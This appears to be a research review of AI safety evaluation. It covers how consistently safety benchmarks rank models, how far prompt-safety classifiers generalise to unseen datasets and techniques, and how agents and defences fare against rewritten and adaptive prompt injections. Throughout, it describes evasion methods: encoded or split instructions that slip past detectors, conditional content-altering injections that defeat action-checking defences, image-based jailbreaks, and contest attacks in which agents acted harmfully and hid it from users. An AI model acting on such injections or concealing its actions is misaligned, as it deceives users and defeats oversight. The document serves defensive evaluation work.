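Four of the ten categories pass: fraud, adult content, physical harm and economic harm. But with only 13 models, a pass by 0.003 is practically the same as a failure by 0.026. The clear gap in scores comes after financial advice. For hate, political campaigning and privacy, a model that ranks well on one benchmark may easily rank badly on another.

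It is often unclear which answers to a privacy prompt are unsafe. For example, one prompt is about how surveillance cameras could help someone obtain private information. Some scorers mark any substantial explanation as unsafe, while others mark only usable steps. The prompts may also differ between benchmarks, because Khan and Hadfield-Menell matched categories by their labels. Either way, saying that a model is good on privacy means little without naming the benchmark.

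The high figures in the third column also show that, within a benchmark, a model's rank on one kind of harm is usually a good guide to its rank on another. Splitting a benchmark into ten categories therefore doesn't give ten separate measurements. The cause could be a general tendency to refuse, like the strong single dimension in HarmBench, or the use of one scorer for everything. The choice of models probably contributes, since models altered to stop refusing will differ greatly from the others in nearly every category.

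### Would another set of benchmarks rank the models the same way?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell cite David Gringras's *Safety Under Scaffolding* as reporting almost no generalisation across benchmarks, but the October 2026 revision is less definite. Gringras (2026) tested six models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the balance between refusing and answering. Each model worked on its own and inside three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work, for instance by splitting a question into parts.

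Gringras calculated a generalisability coefficient, which estimates how much of the difference between models' average scores reflects the models themselves rather than the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. The result was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, so only about a quarter of the difference would be likely to carry over to other benchmarks and scaffolds.

That figure comes from only five models, because a sixth lacked valid sycophancy results, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58, while restoring the records that Gringras excluded, mostly because the wrong model had answered, lowers it to zero. The study therefore can't show that an average safety score is useless, only that nobody has yet established its reliability for these benchmarks.

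Other results are firmer. In the same analysis, the largest source of variation (59%) was that different models did well on different benchmarks. In a separate experiment, five models resisted sycophancy about 20 percentage points more often when they answered freely than when they chose from a list, although the questions were otherwise identical. GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version and Claude Opus 4.6 in the free-response version. Part of the differences between the formats may again come from scoring, because software read the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the free responses.

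### Four agent benchmarks that seem to disagree completely

Li and colleagues surveyed 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and ran twelve models on four of them. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out a user's harmful task. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test indirect prompt injection. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal rules to meet a performance target when there is no attacker.

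These are the published failure rates for six of the twelve models:

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 92% | 42% | 16% |

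Li and colleagues used a statistic called Kendall's W to measure the overall agreement between the benchmarks. They ranked the eleven models that had results on all four benchmarks, once for each benchmark, and added up each model's ranks. If the benchmarks agreed perfectly, the safest model would have a total of 4, the least safe a total of 44, and W would be 1. If the rankings cancelled out, every model would have a total of 24 and W would be 0.

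The result was W = 0.10, with p = 0.94, so random rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the choice of benchmark can produce contradictory verdicts on the same models. But four random rankings have an average W of 0.25, so these benchmarks agreed less than random rankings do on average. That can easily happen by chance, but it can also happen if one of the rankings is in reverse order.

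### The AgentDojo column may run backwards

The AgentDojo results look suspicious because they give a 100% attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6, meaning that every attack in a sample of about 250 succeeded. Li and colleagues calculated this rate as 1 minus a "security" score. The guide to the software version they used, which is based on the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues, describes this score in two contradictory ways, as avoiding the attacker's goal and as the attack success rate. If the score was already the attack success rate, subtracting it from 1 would have made the safest models look the least safe.

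Other tests make this more plausible. In the guide's results, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model, 8.5% of the time. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports success rates of 0.4% to 5% for an attack of the same name against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Claude and GPT models were the hardest to attack.

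The evidence is mixed. On legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), planted instructions succeeded 9.5% to 12.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, but 58% to 59% against GPT-5.4. All of these tests differ from Li and colleagues' in tasks, attacks or models.

Li and colleagues anticipated some doubt about the 100% figures. They argue that very capable agents follow every instruction, including planted ones, and that the models ranked similarly across AgentDojo's main applications. However, the rankings would be just as consistent if the column were reversed.

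The result depends on the direction of this one column. Recalculating W from the rounded rates, with tied models given the same rank, produces 0.19 with the column as published and 0.56 with it reversed. The gap between 0.19 and the reported 0.10 probably comes from rounding or a different treatment of ties. Random rankings would reach 0.56 only once or twice in a hundred tries. Much of that agreement would come from Grok 4.20, which would then be the least safe of the eleven models on all four benchmarks. Without Grok, the remaining agreement could plausibly be due to chance. That would resemble Khan and Hadfield-Menell's finding of a clear outlier at one end and an uncertain order among the rest. Until someone checks the raw results, W = 0.10 is weak evidence that agent benchmarks contradict one another.

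### Bad measurement or different risks?

Even if the published figures are right, low agreement wouldn't necessarily mean the benchmarks are bad. Refusing a criminal's request, ignoring an instruction hidden in an email and obeying the law under pressure to meet a target are different behaviors. If separate categories are worth having, models should rank differently on them.

Disagreement between two tests of the same risk is harder to justify. Li and colleagues included one such pair, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, but ten of the twelve models scored 0% on InjecAgent, so it could barely rank them. It added almost nothing to W except a penalty for Grok.

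Kendall's W can't distinguish the two explanations, because it combines every kind of disagreement into one number. Campbell and Fiske's test can, but it needs at least two benchmarks for each risk, all run on the same models. There are enough benchmarks to do this for agents. Li and colleagues count five that focus mainly on prompt injection, four on misuse and four on misaligned goals. They found none that mainly checks whether an agent behaves the same way when the same situation is worded differently.

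## Do safety classifiers recognise a kind of attack they were not trained on?

Outsiders rarely know what data a chatbot was trained on, so they can't easily tell whether an attack is new to it. Safety classifiers are easier to study because many are small enough to retrain in minutes with one kind of attack left out of the training data.

### Three ways to hold back test data

Suppose a researcher has three datasets of harmful prompts. Datasets A and B both contain plain harmful requests, written as short commands in A and as long questions in B. Dataset C contains role-play jailbreaks. The researcher also has harmless prompts, and uses some for training and others for testing.

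In ordinary cross-validation, the researcher shuffles all the prompts and divides them into five equal parts. The researcher trains the classifier on four parts, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every test prompt is new to the classifier, but the training data includes many others from the same dataset, an advantage that the two leave-out tests remove.

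| Test | Harmful prompts used in training | Harmful prompts used in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | 80% of A, B and C | The other 20% of A, B and C |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | B and C | A |
| | A and C | B |
| | A and B | C |
| Leave-one-category-out | C | A and B |
| | A and B | C |

The two leave-out tests are identical for dataset C, because no other dataset shares its category. For dataset A, one test includes B in the training data and the other doesn't. If the classifier catches 90% of A after training on B and C, but only 50% after training on C alone, then training on B helped it catch more of A.

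Leaving a dataset out of training mainly tests whether a classifier can handle a new source or style. Leaving out a category tests whether it can handle a new harm or a new technique, depending on how the researcher defined the categories. It also tests the classifier on a new source, because removing a category removes whole datasets from training.

Researchers often report the results as an AUC (area under the curve). A classifier typically gives each prompt a score, and the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

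The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a working filter needs one, because it has to block or allow each prompt. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many attacks a detector catches when it wrongly flags at most 1% of harmless prompts.

### Accuracy falls when a dataset is missing

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran all three tests on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifiers are linear probes, which score a prompt using activations, the internal numbers a language model computes as it reads the prompt. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights and leaves the language model unchanged.

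| Base model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with each dataset left out | Published gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share of pairs in the wrong order rose about twentyfold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

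Part of that increase may come from how Fomin calculated the AUC. Six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so they have no AUC of their own. Fomin pooled the scores of 17 classifiers, each trained without a different dataset (two password-guessing datasets counted as one). Their scores may not be on the same scale, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset. But a developer has to set a threshold before a new attack arrives, so a shift in scale would also cause failures in use.

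Accuracy at a fixed threshold also fell, by much more on some datasets than on others. On Jayavibhav, which mixes attacks and harmless prompts, accuracy was 94.5% when the classifier had trained on other prompts from the dataset and 69.1% when it hadn't. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. Detection also depended heavily on the base model. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

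### Leaving out a whole category

Fomin's categories are broad types of input, not harm categories such as fraud or self-harm. These are the accuracies on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Category | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench) | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak, Yanismiraoui) | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect prompt injections (BIPIA, InjecAgent, LLMail-Inject) | 62.3% | 61.6% |
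| Harmless prompts (five datasets) | 94.2% | 90.5% |

Fomin attributes the large drop for harmful requests to the similarity between AdvBench and HarmBench, whose activations resemble each other more than they resemble those of other datasets. When Fomin left out only one of them, the classifier could still learn from the other. When Fomin left out both, the classifier learned only from jailbreaks, injections and other attacks, and it missed more than half of the plain harmful requests.

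The one-point losses for the other attacks are weaker evidence of generalisation than they seem. Jayavibhav and Qualifire, another mixed dataset, also contain jailbreaks, and both apparently stayed in the training data when Fomin left out the jailbreak category. If so, the classifier was still trained on many jailbreaks.

Indirect injections have no obvious leftovers of this kind. But the classifier was right only 62.3% of the time even after training on two other datasets of indirect injections, so those examples had hardly helped. The average also combines changes in opposite directions. Accuracy on LLMail-Inject rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets were also left out of training, so it must have fallen on at least one of them.

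A classifier can perform very differently on two datasets in the same category. When each dataset was left out of its training data in turn, the classifier caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench. Fomin concludes that formatting, style and structure matter a great deal, in addition to the type of attack.

HarmBench's mix of requests may explain much of this gap. AdvBench consists of direct requests for harmful help, but half of HarmBench's 400 text requests ask for copyrighted text or include background information. A request for song lyrics has little in common with a request for help with hacking. A classifier that caught 86% of the 200 plain requests and none of the others would score 43% on HarmBench.

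The results also depend on where the activations are read. Fomin normally read them at the end of the user's message. Reading them a few positions later, just before the model's reply would begin, raised the result for HarmBench to 65.0% but cut the result for LLMail-Inject from 71.4% to 29.1%.

### A cleaner test of new techniques

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts in which the attack technique can change while the malicious aim stays the same. Some harmless prompts use typical attack words such as "ignore", and harmful and harmless instructions appear in the same positions. Akhi trained a small language model as a classifier without any examples of three techniques: encoding an instruction, splitting it into pieces and writing it in another language.

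On a random test set, with every technique included in training, the classifier was 100% accurate. When techniques missing from training made up 60% of the attacks in the test set, its accuracy was 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% it would have scored by labelling everything malicious.

Detection rates again varied widely around the average. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught every attack of a familiar type, 88.1% of the split instructions and 18.2% of the encoded ones. It also caught 75% of the attacks in other languages, but there were only eight of these. A classifier trained on ordinary text may still recognise suspicious words in a split instruction, but encoding removes those words.

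### How a classifier learns the dataset instead of the attack

Every prompt in Mosscap, one of Fomin's datasets, is an attempt to extract a secret password, and all come with the same instructions to the model. A classifier can label the whole dataset correctly by recognising those instructions, without learning anything about how people try to extract passwords. The instructions are a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the right label only because of how someone assembled the data.

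Fomin tested how recognisable the datasets are by training a second classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.6% with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept.

To find individual shortcuts, Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and compared the weight of every feature with its original weight. For feature j, the retention is

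rⱼ = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) ÷ (weight of j with all datasets)

A feature with a weight of 2.0 that never drops below 1.9 when any one dataset is left out has a retention of 0.95, so it is probably useful across datasets. If its weight instead falls to 0.06 without one of the datasets, its retention is 0.03 and most of its value came from that dataset. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, which make up 14 (28%) of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of the top 50 on Gemma-3-27B. With other reasonable cut-offs, the share on Llama ranges from 14% to 56%.

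Deleting the 14 features barely changed the results, because other features could take their place. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the 14 features cause the gap. One-sided datasets can't fully explain the gap, since accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested more directly what such classifiers detect. They trained probes on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, and the probes classified further prompts from the same datasets with over 98% accuracy. A much simpler method that only counts words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

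In the next test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of the prompts but kept the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon became one about making bread. The probes still labelled 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly, so they had been reacting largely to how the requests were phrased. The probes also relied on alarming words, and flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a program).

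The probes missed most of the harmful prompts in unfamiliar datasets. They caught 0% to 31% of HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of AdvBench, depending on the base model and the training data.

### What the attempted remedies achieved

Training on more datasets seems to help. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench after training on a single harmful dataset. Fomin trained a probe for the same model on many more datasets, and it caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. The two studies used slightly different methods, but that probably doesn't explain a difference of nearly 50 points on AdvBench.

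Fomin also tried seven ways of making a classifier rely less on dataset shortcuts:

| Remedy | Change in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise the classifier for using features that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 patterns in the activations that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Give smaller datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Give attack categories equal weight | −0.8 |
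| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Delete the 22 shortcut features on Gemma-3-27B | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The second is the most informative, because removing 16 random patterns instead of those that identify a dataset had almost no effect. The patterns that identify a dataset apparently overlap with those that identify an attack, so removing them also makes attacks harder to detect. The remedy raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. *Beyond AUROC* reports a similar trade-off in jailbreak detectors, where better coverage of one family of attacks can reduce coverage of others.

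One remedy is to add examples of the missing attack to the training data, and Akhi found that very few are needed. Adding 24 encoded or split instructions raised accuracy on a test of those two techniques from 66.7% to 96.5%. Neither more of the original training data nor a larger model made a consistent difference. The improvement held for encodings and wordings that weren't among the 24 examples.

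But the classifier had learned another shortcut. Its training data contained no harmless encoded text, so it learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack. The share of harmless encoded prompts it correctly passed fell from 92.0% before the change to 9.3% afterwards. A benchmark that tested only attacks would have missed this drop and shown a nearly complete success.

Another approach detects that an attack is unfamiliar without trying to classify it. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compares a stream of attack prompts with each known attack method. Its monitor averages the evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if even the best-matching method fits badly three times in a row. It detected 45.8% of unseen sources, and a version that uses the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either monitor to an existing defence increased the share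 of originally successful jailbreaks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points. An attacker who needs only one or two prompts would finish before the first monitor had enough evidence.

Fomin's results have other limits. The probes need access to a model's activations, which companies with closed models rarely give to outsiders. The size of the gap depends on which datasets are in the collection, and datasets built the same way would make it look too small. None of the datasets involves an attacker who revises attacks in response to the classifier.

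### Ten classifiers on published and newly written prompts

Developers of commercial and open safety classifiers seldom publish all their training data, so outsiders can't run a true leave-out test on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) instead tested ten classifiers on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new prompts written for the study, and reported the difference in results between the two sets for nine of the classifiers.

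The published gaps are hard to compare because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. By the study's totals, 500 of the 1,300 published prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A classifier that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much higher on the published prompts. The last column of the table estimates the gap for harmful prompts alone, assuming that each classifier did as well on the ten harmless new prompts as on harmless prompts in general. If a classifier got all ten wrong, its gap would be up to about seven points smaller.

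| Classifier | Accuracy on published prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Published gap (points) | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 47 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 30 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 26 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 39 |
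| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |

The three classifiers that did best on published prompts still have large gaps, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's 26-point gap almost disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set.

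Young suggests that the gaps may reflect contamination, meaning that the classifiers had trained on the published prompts. That is possible, but the new prompts were also harder. Many used a business or research setting to make a harmful request look legitimate, and Young acknowledges that the prompts may be biased towards styles expected to succeed. Published prompts also differ widely in difficulty. Across all ten classifiers, error rates were between 9% and 28% for the categories of JailbreakBench and about 55% for two published collections of jailbreaks.

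Some of the new prompts may also be debatable. One example in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and an employee could have a good reason to ask this. The gap therefore seems more likely to arise mainly because the new prompts are harder, though contamination may add to it. Wang and colleagues also found large gaps in classifiers they had trained themselves on known data, so contamination isn't necessary for a large gap.

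Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how well they generalise, and suggests that the two with the smallest published gaps, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B, might suit a setting where new attacks are likely. This advice is doubtful because a small gap is worth little if the classifier is poor on both sets. The two classifiers were right on only about 65% of harmless prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of cases.

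### Changing the training data and keeping the test

A fairer way to measure how much unfamiliar prompts lower a classifier's score is to keep the test prompts the same and change the training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides results for this comparison. On test prompts from the WildGuardMix dataset, the paper's largest classifier scored 87.7 out of 100 after training on that dataset and 79.0 after training on another, AEGIS 2.0. On AEGIS 2.0 test prompts, the score fell from 87.5 to 81.6 when the training data was WildGuardMix instead of AEGIS 2.0. These losses of six to nine points are much smaller than the largest ones in Young's study.

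Jeon, Medler and colleagues (*Do Encoders Suffice?*, 2026) trained two classifiers to judge a model's responses, using prompts from 14 datasets. They tested the classifiers on nearly 43,000 responses to prompts from JailbreakBench and AILuminate, two benchmarks not used in training. The smaller classifier had an AUC of 0.939 and the larger one 0.929, which suggests that much of their ability to judge responses transferred to the new benchmarks.

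The results at a working threshold are less impressive. The larger classifier caught 85% of harmful responses, but seven in ten of the responses it flagged were labelled harmless. The smaller one raised fewer false alarms but caught only 58% of harmful responses.

It isn't clear how much of the test was new to the classifiers. The same four attack techniques appear in training and testing. Two of the seven judges that labelled the training data follow the scoring rules of the two unseen benchmarks, so the classifiers had indirectly learned those rules. The labels are also puzzling. Jeon and colleagues say that they apply to the prompts, not the responses, but the published rates imply that only 4% or 5% of the cases count as harmful. Most of the prompts come from AILuminate, which consists of requests about hazards, so the share should be much higher if the labels apply to prompts.

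### A defence that carries over to new harms

The best evidence for transfer between harm categories comes from models that accept images as well as text. Adding an image to a harmful request can make such a model answer when it would refuse the text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a defence against this in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*.

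One defence compares a model's average activations for 50 harmful requests that the model answered with its average activations for 50 that it refused. The difference between the two averages is a direction from refusing towards answering. When a new request includes an image, the defence measures how far the image moves the activations in that direction. If the movement is large enough, the defence subtracts it and leaves the rest of the image's effect unchanged.

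Wei and colleagues tested transfer by calculating the direction from one harm category at a time and applying it to the other four. The table shows attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model.

| Harm category tested | No defence | Direction from the general dataset | Direction from one other category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal harm | 76.7% | 4.0% | 3.8–6.4% |
| Financial harm | 90.7% | 23.3% | 19.8–25.4% |
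| Privacy violations | 85.3% | 11.3% | 10.9–13.8% |
| Self-harm | 80.0% | 8.7% | 7.6–10.6% |
| Violence | 92.0% | 14.0% | 13.0–15.2% |

On average across the four unseen categories, each narrow version came within 1.8 points of the general one. Directions calculated from two other datasets worked about as well. This is probably because the defence reverses the effect of adding an image, which is much the same whether the request is about fraud or violence.

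The defence worked less well when the technique changed. When the text was innocuous and the image carried the harmful meaning, attacks on the same model still succeeded 35.3% of the time, down from 67.0%. The defence also doesn't cover jailbreaks that use only text. The category test used one fairly old model and five harms from a single dataset, in which all requests have the same format.

### Near-perfect transfer within one kind of attack

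A new technique can also be easy to detect. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attempts to make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers left each of four attack families out of training in turn, and the detector caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the omitted family, with no false alarms.

All four families have the same aim, so the attacks may have more in common than you would expect from their names. The test could also have been easier because the researchers split one pool of harmless prompts between training and testing. The detector could have succeeded partly by recognising harmless prompts like those in its training data and flagging everything else. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which researchers leave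 out of training both a family of attacks on agents and the harmless sessions recorded on the same computers.

### Which kind of novelty is easiest to handle?

Safety classifiers seem to generalise best to new harms, as long as the technique and format are familiar. This conclusion is tentative because it rests mainly on the five categories tested by Wei and colleagues. Fomin's large drop for plain harmful requests is consistent with it, because that test removed a whole form of input, the direct request without any trick, rather than a subject such as fraud.

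A classifier can lose anywhere from a few points to most of its accuracy when attacks have a different author or format, even if the type of attack is familiar. Training on many datasets reduces the loss, but nobody has yet shown how to predict its size for a particular dataset.

Failure rates are hardest to predict for new techniques. Akhi's classifier missed none of the familiar attack types in its test, but it missed 12% of the split instructions and 82% of the encoded ones. A developer could not have estimated either figure by multiplying the failure rate on familiar attacks by a typical factor, such as two or five, because that rate was zero.

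## Does an agent that resists the tested attacks resist new ones?

Outsiders can test a commercial agent on new attacks by taking attacks it already resists, changing some of their properties and running them again. Chang and colleagues, who had sorted prompt injections by nine properties, tried this in November 2026. Outsiders can't retrain the agent with one kind of attack left out of the training data, as they can with a small classifier.

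### Forty familiar attacks, rewritten

They paired each of the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office suite with one randomly chosen attacker goal. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. It completed every user task and never did what the attacker wanted.

A second model then rewrote the cases so that the planted instruction applied only under some condition, concerned the subject of the user's task, and changed the content of the agent's work instead of its choice of actions. Chang and colleagues chose these three properties because AgentDojo could support them without changes to the software, such as adding a memory. An automated check confirmed that each new case had all three.

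Seven of the 40 rewritten attacks succeeded. Chang and colleagues also ran both sets of cases with four defences:

- CaMeL lets one model plan from the user's request alone, has another handle untrusted text, and enforces rules on the agent's actions.
- MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked and compares the two runs.
- A small DeBERTa classifier looks for injections in what the agent reads.
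- PromptArmor uses a language model to find planted instructions and remove them before the agent sees them.

None of the original attacks succeeded against Luna with any of the defences. The table shows the results for the rewritten attacks, along with results for Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model. "Tasks completed" is the share of user tasks the agent finished while under attack.

| Defence | Luna: attacks that succeeded | Luna: tasks completed | Llama: attacks that succeeded | Llama: tasks completed |
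|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Plotted only | 25% | 35% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| MELON | 20% | Plotted only | 20% | 35% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 7.5% | 40% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% | 5% | 35% |

MELON may have done poorly because a conditional instruction can do nothing during its check. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and looks for behavior that is still suspicious, but the instruction's condition might not be met in that run.

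### How much can 40 cases show?

Each rewritten attack was paired with its original. On Luna with no defence, seven pairs had different outcomes, and in all seven only the rewritten attack succeeded. If rewriting made no difference, either version would have been equally likely to be the one that succeeded in each of these pairs. The chance of the same version succeeding in all seven would then be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%, so the increase is probably real. Its size is much less certain, because with 40 cases, a measured rate of 17.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 33%.

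Most of the differences between the defences could be chance. The same calculation gives a range here because the result depends on how many cases succeeded under both conditions. For PromptArmor or the DeBERTa classifier against no defence (three successes against seven), chance alone would produce a gap this large 13% to 34% of the time. For CaMeL against no defence (one against seven), the figure is 3% to 7%, which is borderline. For CaMeL against MELON (one against eight), it is 2% to 4%, but this is the largest gap among the six possible pairs of defences, and the largest of six gaps will often look significant even when the differences are due to chance.

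The effects on useful work are much clearer. PromptArmor and the DeBERTa classifier let through the same number of attacks, but the agent finished 36 of 40 tasks with PromptArmor and 16 with the classifier. With CaMeL it finished 11. CaMeL's low attack success rate may come partly from these unfinished tasks, since an agent that never writes a summary can't put a false figure in it.

Chang and colleagues picked Luna partly because it had a perfect record on the original attacks, so its result could only stay the same or get worse. A model with a true failure rate of 5% would have about a 13% chance of resisting all 40, so some of the increase may reflect luck on the original attacks. Luck can't explain all of it, because the failure rate also rose from 5% to 25% for Llama, which didn't start with a perfect record, and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini. It rose from 0% to 17.5% for Meta's SecAlign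 70B, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

A bigger limitation is that the experiment tried only one combination of properties, so it can't show which of the three made the difference or whether agents would resist other combinations. The rewriting could also change the user's task and the attacker's goal. Adding a false line to an answer is a smaller request than sending away every file, so some of the new attacks may have been easier. Chang and colleagues therefore call the comparison descriptive and don't claim that the three properties caused the increase.

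### Defences that check actions and miss content

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a larger set of defences. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, they reviewed 41 defences and judged that 34 can't support tasks in which the agent has to act on what its tools return, such as following a setup file or paying whichever supplier turns out to be cheapest. In the five benchmarks they examined, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, the user's request specifies the whole task, so a defence can ignore everything else the agent reads and still do well.

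Their own benchmark, AgentPI, has five kinds of task that depend on tool results, with an attack designed for each. They ran eight defences on GPT-4o mini. Two of the strictest, MELON and Progent, cut the success rate almost to zero for attacks meant to make the agent use the wrong tool. Both did equally well when the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions and one of them was malicious.

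The same two defences barely helped against the other three attacks. These attacks changed a detail the agent had to copy (such as an account number), the facts it used to choose between two actions, or the result of a calculation. In each case, the agent took a permitted action for the wrong reason or with the wrong details.

Progent also made the agent less useful. Even without an attack, the agent completed fewer than 30% of its tasks. It ran about a fifth faster than an undefended agent, apparently because it refused so much so early. Four simpler defences, which reword or mark off untrusted text or add reminders, left the agent about as useful as before but gave almost no protection.

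GPT-4o mini is an old and fairly weak model, and a newer one might notice more of these manipulations. However, in AgentPI, MELON stopped attacks on the agent's choice of tools but missed attacks on content. It also failed to help against the content attacks that Chang and colleagues ran on Luna. A defence tested only against unauthorised actions is therefore likely to miss attacks on content.

### An attacker who can see what failed

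The rewritten AgentDojo attacks were new, but they were a fixed list, written by a model that never saw how the agent or the defences responded. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt can learn where a defence fails.

If a defence stops 99 of the 100 attacks on a list, a fixed test gives an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who discovers which attack got through can use it every time, so that attacker's success rate against the same defence could approach 100%. An adaptive attacker looks for the defence's weakest point, which may not be on the list, so the fixed test's average over the list can understate that attacker's success rate.

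*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defences with low published attack rates failed against attackers who adapted to them.

A fixed test still has a clear advantage because every system faces the same attacks, so a developer can run it before and after a change and attribute the difference to the change. In an adaptive test, each system faces different attacks, and the result depends on the attacker's skill and patience as well as the system. A weak defence can therefore look strong if the attacker is unskilled or gives up early.

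### What open competitions find

Public red-teaming competitions let hundreds of people look for that weakest point. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and participants got every model to commit every kind of violation on the organisers' list at least once.

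The organisers then tested models on a selection of the attacks. With one attempt, models committed between 20% and 60% of the kinds of violation. With ten attempts, most models committed close to 100%, including some that hadn't been in the competition.

In a later competition with a harder goal, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, also hid this from the user in its final reply. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

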